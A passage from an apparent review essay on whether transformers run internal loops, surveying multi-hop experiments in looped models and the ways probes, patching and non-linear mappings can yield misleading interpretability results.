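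Ordinary models also computed the bridge entity for such facts, but only around the seventh of their eight layers, which was too late to look up the next fact. This reproduced, under controlled conditions, the failure that Biran and colleagues inferred in language models.

More passes let the looped models follow longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained several models on chains of up to 12 hops. The models struggled on longer chains when they used the same number of passes as in training. With extra passes, a model trained with six passes reached 14 hops, and one trained with eight reached 19. Too many passes made the models less confident in the correct answer.

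An earlier version of the experiment had seemed even more successful, with models trained on up to 40 hops answering questions with 80. Patching showed that the answers depended almost entirely on the last few relations, which in that data set often determined the answer wherever the chain began. The researchers then rebuilt the facts so that each relation links every entity to a unique counterpart, so the starting point always matters.

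Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a looped model of this kind with 30 million weights and recorded the pass at which the correct answer first ranked top. The median was pass 1 for one or two hops, pass 2 for three to five, pass 3 for six to eight, and pass 4 for nine or ten. These medians exactly match a pattern of one extra pass for every three hops. But a scan that covers 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops after successive passes would give a different median only at five hops, so the range of hops tested is too short to tell the two patterns apart.

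The answer emerged abruptly. In the pass in which it became the top-ranked candidate, its lead over the strongest rival typically changed by about six to eight points on the model's internal scoring scale, far more than in other passes. This is hard to reconcile with slow refinement of one guess. Yet the intermediate entities were not visible through the output layer at any pass. A model can evidently do more work on longer chains, and finish abruptly, without any of the steps being visible through the logit lens.

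### Why is the evidence in language models so weak?

The readout method may have missed the steps. Massoli and colleagues used trained probes on one of Kohli and colleagues' models and found the intermediate entities that reading through the output layer (the logit lens) had not revealed in Lam-Muir's model. By replacing those entities, they also changed the rest of the route. The two models were trained separately, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that failing to find steps with a logit lens is weak evidence against them. Lu and colleagues used two lenses and no trained probes, and they acknowledge that steps in Huginn might be too subtle or too spread out for their methods to detect.

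Training with varying numbers of passes is another possible cause. Huginn was trained this way and had to produce an answer after few passes as well as many, which rewards having a complete guess early and improving it later. Ouro's training creates a similar incentive by scoring the output of every pass. But Kohli and colleagues trained one model with eight passes and another with a number that varied between two and eight, both on the same chains of up to 12 hops, and both reached 19 hops. Varying the number of passes therefore does not prevent a model from using extra passes for extra hops, at least when an early guess is unlikely to be right. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by training two language models that differed only in whether the number of passes was fixed or varied.

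A more basic difficulty is that researchers rarely know which intermediate results to look for in natural text. In one of Curth and colleagues' stories, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother and Juan is Adrian's brother. A model could work forwards and conclude that Jim is Kenneth's grandson, or backwards and conclude that Juan is Gregory's son. Both routes lead to the right answer, that Juan is Kenneth's grandson, but a probe for one route's intermediate results could miss the other's. For most text, researchers don't even have a list of the possible routes.

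Training on ordinary text may also do little to teach models long chains. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics and found that later steps did use deeper layers, especially in models that shared layers and did not have to predict the wording of the questions. A Llama model they fine-tuned on mathematics mostly kept its old behaviour. They examined only a few examples, but the contrast suggests that the training data and objective matter as well as the architecture. A result from Ouro also supports this. After training on a task with explicit hops, and with a small added layer to steer it, the model followed eight hops in four passes.

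## Can a wrong explanation pass these tests?

A wrong explanation can pass almost any of the tests described so far. One reason is that a network's internal vectors contain far more information than the network uses. Another is that researchers often train their tools to find a match, and a trained tool may do part of the computation itself.

### Information the model never uses

A probe can read a quantity that has no effect on the output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects has an extra neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as it did without it, yet a probe can read the subject's gender perfectly from the neuron.

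A weaker probe is less likely to do the computation itself, but it may miss information that the model stores in a complicated form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists several proposed compromises, such as measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and concludes that the debate about probe complexity was never resolved.

### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

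Patching can test whether the model uses a quantity. But a whole vector holds many quantities, so researchers often patch only one direction within it. In distributed alignment search, they train that direction until swapping values along it has the effect their hypothesis predicts.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a patch can succeed through parts of the network that normally play no role. Its simplest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input, x.

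| Unit | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | x | 1 |

Unit 3 alone determines the output. Unit 1 is disconnected from the output, and unit 2 is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it weren't.

Suppose the input is 1 and the donor's input is 5. The patch acts only on the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. These two units add up to 1 in the first run and 5 in the donor run, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden values change from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch appears to have replaced the input, although unit 3 still holds the original value.

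Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the milk to", which should end with "Mary". They chose an MLP layer where earlier work had found no significant contribution to this task, and trained a direction in it to carry information about the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, which was 140.7% before this removal and 127.5% after it. An effect above 100% reverses the average preference.

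Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can reject a correct explanation. They apply it to unit 3 in the small network. After they remove the ignored part of the unit's direction, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

However, their result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. An ordinary patch uses a direction of length one, and rescaling the shortened direction to that length makes the output 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5, because only one direction is possible after the removal in a network with a single output. The check therefore cannot distinguish the faithful direction from the misleading one in this network, whichever side is right about GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are somewhat artificial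 in their toy example, since rotating the hidden layer can swap the roles of the two directions.

Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patches in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the model's preference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The patch has a real effect on either reading. It is still disputed whether that effect reflects how the model normally works, which is what matters for whether a model runs a loop.

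If patching a trained direction has a larger effect than patching the whole vector, that is a warning sign but not proof of an error. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) observes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than patching the whole vector at the same place, which scored 123.6%.

*Parasite Features* shows that the problem can arise without a dormant unit. A patch could combine the useless gender neuron with the direction that the model normally uses to choose between "is" and "are". Swapping the subject's gender along this combined direction would change the verb, as if the model used gender to choose it. Sutter and colleagues found spurious features of this kind in trained models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Similarly, a patch could combine a readable but unused intermediate state with a direction that controls the answer.

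Some of the causal evidence for loops is less vulnerable to this problem, because a false match is less likely when researchers don't select a direction for its effect on the answer. Zhou and colleagues copied whole vectors between runs of their finite-state machine models, so they had no trained direction that could create a false match. Massoli and colleagues replaced only part of a vector, but they chose that part because it identified the current entity, not because it changed the answer.

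### Ablations that create unfamiliar states

Zeroing a unit can ruin every answer even if the unit contains no information about the input. For example, the unit might always hold 10, which the next layer uses to scale its other inputs. Resampling, which replaces the unit's value with one from another run, would leave it at 10. But a value from a real run can still disrupt the network if it conflicts with the other values there, as may have happened when Sesodia and colleagues copied states between different rings.

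A backup component can also hide the damage from an ablation. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found that this happens in large language models. Ablating the suspected backup at the same time can reveal the damage.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the parity of two bits. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

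The first search found 85 parts of the network that could each do the task alone without errors. The next step assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in these parts and kept the assignments that matched the neurons' activations. An average of 536 assignments worked for each part, giving more than 45,000 explanations. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to swaps exactly as each algorithm predicted. It found 159 matches, including some for both algorithms.

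Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first type of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

These counts probably exaggerate the difficulty for research on loops. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Many of the explanations also place the same algorithm in different neurons, which makes little difference to whether it is a loop. But two different algorithms matched perfectly, which is a serious problem because swaps alone could not show which one the network used.

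Méloux and colleagues accept that large transformers may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also discuss whether a unique explanation is necessary, since several may be good enough for predicting or controlling a model. For loops, however, rival explanations can give different predictions for longer inputs, so researchers can often test which one is better.

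### One task, two learned algorithms

Separate networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task. One example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that small transformers arranged the numbers in circles but combined them in two different ways.

On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. The "clock" algorithm adds these angles to get 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, the position of 3. The "pizza" algorithm finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. From the centre of the circle, this midpoint is at 225 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 450.

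The pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read. Models compensate by using several circles with different spacings, but the models' confidence still depends on the distance between the two numbers. The clock algorithm would not produce this dependence, so Zhong and colleagues used it to tell the two algorithms apart.

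A probe that finds the circles would give the same result for both algorithms. Small changes to the model's settings or starting weights could determine which algorithm it learned, and some models ran more than one in parallel.

### A mapping that can fit anything

Patching a direction assumes that the network stores each quantity linearly. If it doesn't, researchers can train a non-linear mapping between the network's vectors and the variables of the proposed algorithm. They translate the vectors into variables, replace one variable's value with its value from another input, translate back and let the network finish. Interchange accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

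Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without limits on the mapping, this procedure can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The proof's other main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. The mapping itself can then do the computation that researchers attribute to the network. It can in effect recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose a vector that makes the network output that answer.

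Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On sentences with two names, like those in the GPT-2 experiment, non-linear mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. In a model with 410 million weights, a powerful mapping was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear mappings followed the model's performance more closely.

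The result is limited because a mapping that exists in theory may be impossible to learn from a reasonable amount of data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. This suggests testing mappings on new names, since a mapping that describes the model's own computation should work for those too.

Another possible answer is to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no pretrained large language model was then known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. But the spurious features in *Parasite Features* came from linear mappings, so this restriction is not enough by itself.

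### Trying the tests on known programs

One way to check a test is to apply it to a network whose algorithm is known. RASP, a programming language from *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021), describes algorithms using operations that a transformer can perform. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), converts RASP programs into transformer weights.

For example, a program can calculate the share of 1s so far at each position in the list 1, 0, 1, 1. An MLP marks each 1, and an attention head averages the marks at each position and all earlier ones, which gives 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Because the compiler determines where each quantity goes, researchers can check whether their tests find the right quantities in the right places.

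Compiled networks are unusually tidy, however, because Tracr gives each variable its own set of directions, while trained networks often mix variables. InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues (2024), is meant to be a more realistic test. Its networks are trained so that swapping their internal values has the same effect as swapping variables in a known algorithm, and so that components outside the intended circuit don't affect the output. The weights come from training, as in an ordinary model, but researchers still know which circuit a test should find.

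Networks whose mechanisms are known have exposed weaknesses in the tests. The three-unit network shows that a successful patch can act through the wrong units, and the untrained language models show that a flexible mapping can find an algorithm where none exists. Known networks can also support a test, as when the parity model that had to reveal one bit per pass confirmed that convergence times can detect a serial process.

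Compiling three parity programs would be useful for checking tests of loops. One would update a running parity, another would count the 1s, and the third would use a parallel scan. All three give the same answers, so a test that cannot tell them apart would reveal little about a trained model. RASP programs have a fixed number of operations, so the loop would have to be written out step by step across the layers.

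### An algorithm that explains its own mistakes

A good explanation should also account for the model's errors. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers that add one to a binary number. Structural recursion solves a problem by applying the same rule to a smaller part of it. If the last bit is 0, the rule here changes it to 1 and stops. If the last bit is 1, the rule changes it to 0 and repeats on the remaining bits. For example, 1011 becomes 1100.

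The models had two layers to read the number and two to write the answer, and were trained on numbers of up to 17 bits. To work out what the models had learned, Zhang and colleagues changed tokens and position codes while the models were writing. Models that wrote the leftmost bit first could usually recover from a wrong token. But changing a position code could make them start the final run of zeros early or stop writing, so they were relying mainly on position.

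The researchers concluded that these models copy the beginning of the number, write a 1, and fill the remaining places with zeros. For 1011, the model copies the first 1, writes another 1, and writes two zeros. It gets the right answer without applying the rule bit by bit.

The method fails when every bit is 1. For example, 111 has no 0 to change into a 1, so the answer to 111 + 1 needs an extra digit, giving 1000. The models failed on all such inputs, despite being almost perfect on the rest. Under one training setting, 91% of these failures left out a single zero, as in 100 instead of 1000. The paper says the reconstructed algorithm correctly predicted the failures, but it also says the researchers noticed them in testing, so it is unclear whether the prediction came first. The missing zero is still good evidence because the explanation accounts for both the inputs that fail and the form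 of the error.

Models that wrote the rightmost bit first used a different method. They wrote zeros until they had written a 1, then copied the rest of the number. When Zhang and colleagues replaced one of the zeros with a 1, the models switched to copying and completed the rest accurately about 93% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also call this method non-recursive, but it uses the written output to track whether the carry is finished, so it is closer to a loop than the method for the other order.

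Linear probes were less informative. They could not detect from the encoder's average vector whether a number required recursion, and they found only limited information about recursion depth in the decoder. Adding more copies of the difficult cases to the training data greatly improved accuracy on them, with little effect on other inputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that this remedy requires knowing which cases will be difficult, which depends on understanding the algorithm the model has learned.

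They saw a similar pattern when models listed the nodes of unfamiliar trees. Suppose the root is a, with c on the left and t on the right. Preorder lists the root first, giving a, c, t. The input already has the nodes in this order, so the model only has to copy them and ignore the brackets. Inorder puts the root between its branches, giving c, a, t, so copying doesn't work. The models learned preorder but failed completely at inorder.

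### Learning how long a loop should run

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied a calculation with two loops whose lengths depend on the input. It comes from the Collatz sequence, which replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2 and an even number with n/2. The models received an odd number and had to apply the first rule until the result was even, then halve it until it was odd again. Starting from 11, the first loop runs twice, giving 17 and 26, and the second runs once, giving 13.

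Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models on about 300 million examples with inputs of up to a trillion. Each model read and wrote numbers in a different base, from 2 to 57. Accuracy varied greatly, but for most of the weaker models it stopped at one of a few levels.

| Accuracy | Examples of bases | Loop lengths learned (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | (1, 1) |
| 37% | 11 | The above and (2, 1) |
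| 55–56% | 5, 13, 19 | The above, (1, 2) and (3, 1) |
| 70–71% | 7, 21, 27 | The above, (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) |
| 99.7% | 24, 32 | Nearly all those common in the data |

The levels match how often each pair of lengths occurs. Both loops run once for a quarter of odd numbers, and each extra repetition of either loop halves that share. During training, accuracy jumped each time a model learned another pair, and models in all bases learned the pairs in the same order. The last few binary digits of the input determine both lengths, which helps explain why models generally did better in even bases than in odd ones. Even the base-32 model, one of the best, failed on every input whose first loop ran more than nine times.

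Across the models, more than 90% of failures matched a correct calculation with the wrong loop lengths. For example, the first loop turns 21 into 32, and halving that five times gives the correct answer, 1. The base-27 model had learned up to three halvings for numbers of this kind, so it would give 4. When a calculation needed a longer first loop than the models had learned, they usually answered as if that loop had the longest length they had learned and the second loop ran once.

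Charton and Narayanan conclude that the arithmetic is easier to learn than the number of repetitions. Their other experiments show that a shortage of long examples does not fully explain this difference. After training on more inputs with long first loops, odd-base models got almost no answers right, and results in even bases were mixed. The models also did not seem to convert numbers to binary first, because transformers trained only to convert between bases almost always failed unless one base was a multiple of the other. How odd-base models find the relevant binary digits remains unknown.

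These results don't show that the models run loops internally. For any fixed pair of lengths, a single formula gives the answer without repetition, and the models appear to have learned these formulas one pair at a time. A general loop with a working stopping rule should handle many new lengths at once. Charton and Narayanan say they give a full account of the algorithm, but they studied only the models' answers. Their account predicts those answers very well but doesn't explain how the network calculates them.

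### What a convincing report should contain

Researchers who claim to have found a loop should name the most plausible alternatives and state what each one predicts before running their tests, as Li and colleagues did. Their causal tests should replace an intermediate state, ideally with one from a run that has different steps remaining, and show that the model applies the next step to the new value. If they train a direction or mapping for the swap, they should test it on symbols or names not used to train it. They should also report what happens when they patch the whole vector and when they repeat the procedure on an untrained network. A high score on the untrained network would mean the method can create the effect it is supposed to detect.

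Researchers should train models from several seeds and report how many learned the task, how many showed the proposed mechanism and what the others did. For example, the one-step-per-pass pattern would look much more general if Wu, Hu and Zhang had reported only a model that showed it.

Finally, the explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs, and the predictions should be recorded before the test. Predicting the specific wrong answer is more informative than predicting only that accuracy will fall, because almost any shortcut can fail on a long input. For example, a model that can complete only eight steps might answer a nine-step problem with the state after step eight. Doing so consistently would be much stronger evidence for a loop than the drop in accuracy alone.
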